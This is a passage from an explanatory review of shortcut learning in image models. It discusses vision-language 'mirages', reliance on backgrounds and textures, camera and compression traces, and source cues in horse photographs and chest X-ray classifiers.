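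The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little useful text. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the second, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answers from that. If they are right, removing guessable questions would help only with the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational and they didn't test it by changing the models' internal activity.

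Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to how models are trained. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average loss equals the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known:

loss without image − loss with image = I(answer; image | question)

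The better a question's wording predicts the answer, the less a model gains in training from learning to use the image. For example, suppose the wording makes "yes" 90% likely and the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores the image has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the wording made both answers equally likely. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so models aren't trained to detect them.

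Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline questions when the right image was missing. They paired each of 3,000 training questions with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and an unrelated image, and the models learned to answer only when shown the right one. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as a different patient's X-ray. The reduction carried over to MMStar, where the rate fell from 38% to 5% and accuracy on the original questions changed by less than a percentage point. But the training also made models decline some questions shown with the right image, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of a single model.

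This training doesn't make the benchmark questions any harder to guess. A model that has learned to decline when the image is missing will have a low blind score even on questions whose answers are obvious from the text. To check whether a benchmark is guessable, a researcher would still need a model that answers every question.

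## Backgrounds, textures and camera traces in object recognition

A model that needs the image to answer can still rely on the wrong cues in it. In object recognition, where a model names the main object in a photograph, researchers have studied three such cues in depth: the background, the texture of the object's surface, and traces that cameras and editing software leave in the pixels. People use backgrounds and textures too, so it's often debatable whether a model that relies on them is making a mistake.

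### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, describe a commercial image-tagging service that recognized cows in alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. To study the problem systematically, they used pictures from 20 camera traps, cameras left in one place to photograph passing animals. Pictures from the same camera have nearly the same background, so a network might learn to associate a particular hillside with coyotes.

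The researchers trained a network on pictures from some of the locations. It misclassified about 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from other locations. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%.

The error rate more than doubled at new locations even after cropping removed most of the background, so the background can't be the only reason. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same pictures to study how well models transfer between regions, lists other difficulties, including poor light at night, motion blur, and animals very close to the lens. These can also differ between cameras. The experiment is good evidence that a model will do worse at a new site, but it doesn't isolate one cue.

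### Recombining objects and backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the two sources of information by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs. They grouped many of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They then made several altered versions of the images:

- In the background-only versions, they covered the object with a black box or with a repeated strip of its surroundings, or blacked out its exact shape.
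- In the object-only version, they put the object on a black background.
- In "mixed-same", they put the object on a background from another image of the same class.
- In "mixed-random", the background came from a random class.
- In "mixed-next", it always came from the next class in a fixed list, so that it consistently pointed to the same wrong answer.

Networks trained only on backgrounds scored about 40–50% on ordinary images, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the area covered to hide the object. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only tests.

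These scores show that backgrounds predict the label. Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary networks on the mixed images to find out whether they use the backgrounds. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
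| Background only (repeated strip) | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-random | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Mixed-same minus mixed-random | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Comparing the two mixed sets is fairest because both contain rough edges and other flaws from pasting. ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored about 20 points lower on the mixed-random images than on the originals, but it lost 14 of those points even when the new background came from the right class. Pasting and the loss of the original scene therefore lowered this network's score more than a background from the wrong class did, while the reverse was true for the network trained on nine classes.

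Across the networks tested, the difference between the two mixed sets was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why ImageNet training helped. Training on narrower categories reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

Two other results are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This figure reflects the worst of many backgrounds tried with each object, much as the SQuAD test kept the most damaging of several distracting sentences. The researchers also report that networks trained on the original images needed the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. They counted an image if the network got the original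 right but failed on the mixed-random version. Some of those failures probably came from the pasting or from a misleading new background, so the true share may be lower.

Training on mixed-random images greatly reduced the use of backgrounds. A network trained on them scored 17 points higher on mixed-random images and 22 points higher on mixed-next images than a network trained on the originals, but it scored somewhat lower on the originals. Networks with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better on the mixed images, even though they were better at classifying backgrounds alone. These networks had learned to use both the object and the background, and the background misled them less often.

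A network may also fail to recognize an object on plain black just because the picture is unusual, so *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tests objects on three neutral backgrounds: black, white and random noise.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In ImageNet, nobody knows exactly how strongly each background predicts each label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) set the strength of this cue themselves by building Waterbirds, a dataset for the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, placing 95% of the training set's waterbirds on water and 95% of its landbirds on land.

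The bird and the background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The next table gives the real size of each training group and a hypothetical model's accuracy on new images from that group.

| Group | Training images | Share | Imaginary model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
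| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96% |

If the test has the same proportions as the training set, the model's average accuracy is

0.730 × 99% + 0.038 × 80% + 0.012 × 60% + 0.220 × 96% ≈ 97%

The model's worst-group accuracy is 60%. If it misclassified every waterbird on land, its worst-group accuracy would fall to zero, but its average accuracy would fall by less than one point.

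The real figures are close to the imaginary ones. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and an accuracy of 60.0% on the group it classified worst. It had classified nearly all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorized those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

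Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This raised worst-group accuracy to 77%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorization harder, raised it to 85%. The same penalty without group DRO lowered it to 21%, because the network could no longer memorize the exceptions and nothing else in training led it to classify them correctly.

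The measure also works for text. On MultiNLI, the researchers defined groups by the label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, a known annotation artifact. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. But like a challenge set, the measure tests only for cues that someone already suspects.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Background studies assume that a network should rely on the object. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked which features of the object it uses. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters across the whole image, and many researchers had assumed that they combined the edges found by these filters into complete shapes.

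To test this, the researchers made cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its three most likely answers was a cat.

People and networks sorted such images into 16 categories. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the percentage that matched the shape.

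| Observer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The new textures did not predict the label, so a network had to use other features. The change from 22% to 81% shows that ResNet-50 can learn to rely more on shape than on texture if the training data requires it.

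An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five guesses for only 16% of the repainted images. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images reached 79% on new ones and 83% on ordinary photographs, although it had not trained on any. The ordinary network reaches 93% on ordinary photographs, so texture evidently helps with that benchmark. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy slightly above the usual level.

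The percentages in the table leave out answers that matched neither cue, which can be common. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a similar test of five leading networks, using objects with an outline but no shading. The networks named the shape more often than the texture (35% of trials against 27%), and over a third of their answers matched neither. People asked to go by shape were right 87% of the time, far more often than the networks, and those asked to go by texture were right 56% of the time.

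### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three main objections to the cue-conflict test. First, the "texture" in these images often includes colours and recognizable pieces of outline, so a chair's texture may contain parts of a chair. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contains much more texture than shape. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

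They therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. To disrupt shape, they cut images into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid was meant to disrupt the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid was meant to disrupt the smaller parts as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs. This time people chose from written category names.

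The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

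CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, had the results closest to people's. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when textures were smoothed but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and have no inherent texture bias.

Burgert and colleagues' own measurements weaken that conclusion. By their metrics, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture information in a sample of images, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information. A network that relied equally on both features would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates straight edges that don't exist in ordinary photographs. They chose most of the photographs because an ordinary ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, which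 may have favoured images with several strong cues.

Comparisons between people and models are more reliable, because all were tested on images altered in the same way. Every change, including the smoothing of texture, reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy more than people's. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy the network kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle, without changing its design.

Burgert and colleagues also found that the most useful features depend on the kind of image. Removing colour substantially hurt most of the medical-image models, and smoothing out texture hurt models trained on aerial and satellite pictures. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so a model that identifies them by texture is probably doing the task as intended.

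### Recognizing an outline by itself

Researchers led by Biyu J. He of New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026). Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or many small copies of an object packed together, which kept its internal details but hid the usual outline. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) dates the study to 17 September 2026.

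In the study, published in *iScience*, the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall silhouette was available, and none matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions. Voss reports that the researchers see the gap as structural and not as a matter of data or scale. But the study compared existing networks that differ in both design and training, so it can't easily show whether other training would close the gap.

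The result fits an earlier finding in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) that networks could use short edges and the relations between neighbouring edges, but seemed insensitive to how the parts fit together as a whole. BagNet is an extreme case, because it adds up evidence from small patches and ignores where they are. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) notes that BagNet made errors similar to those of several standard networks.

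The three kinds of experiment measure different things:

- Cue-conflict images measure which feature a network follows when two features disagree.
- Suppression measures how much accuracy a network loses when one feature is weaker.
- Silhouettes measure how well a network can manage with the outline alone.

The results can all be true of the same network, which can prefer texture, recognize objects without it, and fail on silhouettes. Suppose a network adds up points for each category and picks the one with the most, as long as it has at least two. In an ordinary photo of a cat, the fur gives "cat" three points and the contours of the ears and paws give it two. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by three to two. If the fur is blurred away, "cat" still wins with two points. If a silhouette hides most of the inner contours, "cat" may get only one point, which isn't enough.

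The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as texture. Neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine, in *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, that texture can be thought of as "shape at a fine scale". An elephant's wrinkles could count as either texture or local shape. Both sides agree that the older CNNs relied heavily on small-scale patterns and used the overall outline much less than people do.

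Researchers disagree about what causes the texture bias of CNNs. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it comes from their architecture and that more data or image augmentation won't fix it. The results for ResNet-50 count against the strong form of this claim, because changes in training alone raised the model's preference for shape and its tolerance of shuffling. But they don't show that the model learned to use the whole outline, so Kayyam could still be right that the architecture prevents this.

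*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this ability more directly. It uses pairs of images made from the same pieces, arranged to show different objects, so a network has to use the arrangement to name both. BagNet scored at chance, as expected, while other models varied widely. Models that did well also tended to do better on other shape-dependent tests, including tests with noisy images. Current networks therefore differ considerably in how they use overall shape, though all of them still do worse than people on silhouettes.

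### Traces of compression and cameras

Some cues are invisible to people. Visual encoders are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and those programs usually treat images with similar numbers as similar in content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the numbers from 47 encoders also reflect how someone took or saved the picture.

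Researchers saved ImageNet photographs at six levels of JPEG compression, which shrinks files by discarding fine detail, and trained a linear classifier to identify the level from an encoder's output. With encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80%, as it could for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, generally retained the least information about this processing.

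Camera traces are harder to test for because people use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier might identify a camera by recognizing a subject, such as birds. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues blacked out the central 95% of each photo, which left too little to recognize the subject. Classifiers for all the caption-trained encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

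To see whether these traces affect predictions, the researchers labelled each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar encoder output. For a heavily compressed test image of a dog, one condition used heavily compressed training images of dogs and lightly compressed training images of everything else. The other condition reversed the compression levels of the training images. Accuracy differed substantially between these conditions for some encoders, most of all for those trained on captions. When compression levels were assigned at random, and so did not line up with the categories, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same level.

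A test with real cameras gave a similar result. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo of a pair, an encoder had to find the other among photos of different things. Some encoders were almost perfect when the wrong photos came from the other type of camera, but the accuracy of such an encoder could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. The encoder sometimes rated a different object photographed with the same type of camera as more similar to the query than the same object photographed with the other type.

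In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. Among 40 million captioned web images with camera information, photos about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from the players. A network can use traces of such settings as a weak clue to a photo's subject.

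To test whether such links make networks sensitive to the traces, they added stronger ones to ImageNet. They assigned each of its 1,000 categories one of 22 compression settings and varied how many images followed the assignment. When every image followed it, the setting alone narrowed the possible answers from 1,000 to about 45. As the link grew stronger, ResNet-50 became less accurate on the original test images and more accurate on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. An in-distribution test alone would therefore have shown higher accuracy without revealing the shortcut.

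The network also became better at detecting resizing and camera makes, although the researchers had manipulated only compression, so it had apparently become sensitive to low-level traces in general. In a second experiment, they trained networks on three equally large sets of captioned photos with weak, ordinary or strong links between subjects and camera settings. Stronger links made the encoders' predictions more sensitive to camera traces. These experiments are much better evidence of what causes this sensitivity than comparisons of existing encoders, which differ in many other ways. But the links planted in ImageNet were far stronger than the natural ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the natural link between compression and category was 0.047, compared with about 0.8 when 80% of images followed the assignment.

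Randomly blurring training images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to camera traces. It also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. This improvement may not come from removing camera traces, because training on greyscale images also prepares a model for black-and-white drawings. For encoders that were already trained, Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra layer to hide compression traces, which reduced sensitivity to other traces too. The layer often improved results on unusual images but sometimes worsened them for encoders that were less sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2.

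Sensitivity to traces can be useful in other tasks. The networks trained with strong compression links were better than the ordinary one at detecting AI-generated images, which requires finding small irregularities in the pixels.

### Photographing objects in unusual positions

Most of these tests alter existing photographs, which can introduce flaws. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu and colleagues had crowd workers take new ones. They told workers which room to put a household object in, how to turn it, and from what angle to photograph it, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

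Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet. The drop can't be attributed to backgrounds alone, because rotation and viewpoint also changed. Many photographs also contain several objects, and a network may name the wrong one. In a reanalysis published in 2020, Ali Borji recovered part of the loss by cropping the photographs to the intended object.

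Later models have closed much of the gap. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 32.6% for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, although both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. By 2023, a Google model with 22 billion parameters had reached 87.6% on ObjectNet. CLIP and the Google model were trained on very large collections of web images, which probably include many more objects in odd places and positions than ImageNet does. Their scores show that they recognize objects much more reliably under these conditions, but not whether they do so by using the object's overall shape.

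## Marks of an image's source in horse photographs and chest X-rays

When many pictures of one category come from the same source, a model can identify the category by recognizing the source. The best-known examples are horse photographs with a copyright tag and chest X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of disease. Researchers found many of these marks of an image's source with attribution maps, then edited some of the images to check whether the models relied on the marks.

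### The copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes small patches from fixed areas of the image. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The network was much better overall, but the two were almost equal on horses, with average precisions of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

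The network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher vector maps highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

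The tag caused these predictions, but it can't account for the classifier's whole score on horses, since four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Other context helped, such as the hurdles at riding competitions. Torralba and Efros had warned that a boat detector might identify boats by the water below them. This classifier mainly did so, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

### How relevance propagation works

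Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's score for a category among the pixels of the image. It works backwards through the model:

1. Take the score for the category, such as "horse".
2. Divide it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed.
3. Divide each unit's share among its own inputs in the same way, and continue down to the pixels.
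4. Add up the shares that reach each pixel and colour the pixel accordingly.

In symbols, the relevance R of unit i is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 8, and two units contributed 6 and 2. The first unit got two thirds of its input from a pixel in the tag and one third from a pixel on the horse's leg, so the tag pixel receives 4 and the leg pixel receives 2. The second unit got half its input from the same leg pixel and half from a pixel in the grass, so each receives 1. The tag pixel ends up with 4, the leg pixel with 3 and the grass pixel with 1, which add up to the original 8.

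Contributions in a real model can also be negative, and the map depends partly on which of several rules is used to handle them. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers had to spread relevance evenly over whole patches, which made its maps coarser than the network's.

### Grouping maps to find unusual strategies

Inspecting thousands of maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

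1. It computes an attribution map for every image in a category.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 squares.
3. It links each map to the maps most similar to it, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. It estimates how many groups there are from the eigenvalues of the network of links. Several values near zero followed by a sudden jump indicate that number of well-separated groups.
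5. A person looks at examples from each group.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait and the other in landscape photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones from the rest, because the tag covers few pixels.

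SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this mostly added plain blue sky, and the network used the padding to recognize aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 categories by hand.

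### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network trained on X-rays from one hospital system would work in another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

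The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
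| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse on the other site's X-rays than on those from their own. Both also scored somewhat lower on the Indiana X-rays, but those differences could be due to chance, because the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The score of 0.931 is the most misleading. The network trained on both hospital systems was about as good within each system as the network trained only there. Its high combined score came from comparing patients at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

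A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose hospital A has 100 patients, 40 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 100 patients, 10 of them with pneumonia. A model recognizes the hospital and gives every patient at A a higher score than every patient at B. There are 50 sick and 150 healthy patients, which makes 7,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient:

- In 40 × 90 = 3,600 pairs, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the model ranks them correctly.
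- In 10 × 60 = 600 pairs, the sick patient is at B and the healthy one at A, so the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 3,300 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital and tie, which counts as half right.

AUC = (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70

Within either hospital, the model's AUC is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 overall if both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia.

A real network can use this rule only if it can recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was the metal token that radiographers place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because much of the rest of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided the network's final map of an NIH X-ray into 49 regions,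 an average of 36 regions each indicated NIH with at least 95% confidence.

Training on images from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two units used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only after going back to look at them.

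Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal disease rates cause networks to use the hospital as a cue. They drew 10,000 patients from each of NIH and Mount Sinai, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
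| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals as the rates became more unequal, but they did not improve in Indiana. Unequal rates may have made them worse there, but the margins of error are wide because Indiana had few cases. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. Pooling the data may have helped it, even though its score at those two hospitals greatly overstated how well it would do elsewhere.

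### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. They often trained these networks on COVID-19 images from one collection and images without COVID-19 from another. This is more extreme than the pneumonia case, because a network can get every answer right by recognizing which collection an image came from.

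DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. Their second combined two collections from the region of Valencia in Spain, which they expected to differ less from each other. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

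The networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Using the more similar Spanish collections did not prevent the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excessive complexity was probably not the cause. Another possible cause was that scientific papers tend to print obvious cases of COVID-19, while the Spanish collection included patients who had tested positive but whose lungs looked normal. But the drop remained when they counted only Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

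They then made attribution maps by comparing each X-ray with a set of reference X-rays and measuring how the differing pixels affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

A second method used generative networks to redraw COVID-negative X-rays to look COVID-positive, and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually classified the redrawn images as the new category, so the changes included most of the features the classifiers relied on.

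Finally, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative X-ray, but fell only from over 99.9% to about 99% for the positive one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size, so the marker had a strong effect. The positive X-ray still contained enough other evidence, medical or not, for the model to classify it as positive.

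DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from the other dataset. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and appear to generalize. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

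Other tests of COVID-19 detectors had mixed results. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) tested two published models on X-rays taken before the pandemic, so every COVID-19 diagnosis was wrong. COVID-Net gave a false positive for 55.3% of the images in one collection and 23.4% in another, while CoroNet did so for 1.3% and 0.06%. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports steady AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on four clinical datasets. That model appears to depend much less on one hospital's practices, but its scores are well below the near-perfect ones of the early studies. At a fixed threshold, it found only about half of the COVID-19 cases.

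These failures probably harmed few patients. In a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that doctors probably used such models rarely or never, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Classifying images without the object

Researchers can also look for marks of the source by removing the object from every image. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) describe one such partial-input test in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*. They cut a 20 × 20 pixel piece of seemingly blank background from each image, then train and test a network on those pieces alone. The table includes their own results and those of earlier studies.

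| Dataset | Task | Accuracy from background pieces | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Faces B | Identify a person | 87.8% | 3.6% |
| Kvasir | Classify images from inside the digestive tract | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| COIL-20 | Identify an object on a turntable | 27.8% | 5% |
| Imagenette | Recognize ten ImageNet categories | 17% | 10% |

The cues are probably stronger in the face and turntable images because a photographer usually takes all the pictures of one person or object in the same session, whereas Imagenette's photographs came from many places. The Imagenette result is also harder to interpret because a corner of an ordinary photograph may contain sky or grass, which can help identify the object regardless of the camera.

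The same kind of test found signs of bias in COVID-CT, a set of lung scans. In the nearest equivalent for chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital from most single regions of an image. That evidence is less direct because each region in the network's final layer also carries information from the surrounding pixels.

The test requires a part of the image that is clearly irrelevant, and many medical images have none. Erukude and colleagues propose altering the whole image instead. They smooth it with a median filter and apply a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. If a network trained on the altered images does as well as one trained on the originals, they suspect the dataset contains a cue. Accuracy fell from 59% to 49.5% on Imagenette but stayed at 100% on COIL-20 and rose from 70% to 80% on Yale face photographs.

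This evidence is much weaker than the results from background pieces. The face set has only 165 images, about 25 of them for testing, so a ten-point rise amounts to two or three faces. COIL-20's objects may also just be easy to recognize after smoothing.

### What attribution maps leave open

An attribution map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but this is often not enough to identify the cue it used. If a map highlights the diaphragm, the model might be responding to the patient's posture, the angle of the beam or a medical condition. Some cues are present throughout the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test a dataset for one known shortcut. These classifiers showed that both sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. A model that relied on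 sharpness could still produce a reassuring map centred on the lungs, because the lungs are as sharp as the rest of the image.

Different attribution methods can produce different maps for the same model. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared methods on a network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball. Relevance propagation highlighted the tunnels that the network had learned to dig through the wall. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, did not. Attribution methods can also highlight whatever stands out in an image, whether or not the model has learned to use it.

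Maps are still useful for ruling out a suspected cue. The neural network in the horse study recognized every horse in one group of photographs where many of the animals were jumping hurdles. It could have relied on the hurdles, but its maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. A few maps can still mislead about how a model usually behaves. Janizek told the Allen School that problems with the COVID-19 models became clear only after looking at many X-rays. Edits such as moving the copyright tag or swapping the side markers provide stronger evidence than maps.

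### Models trained without labels

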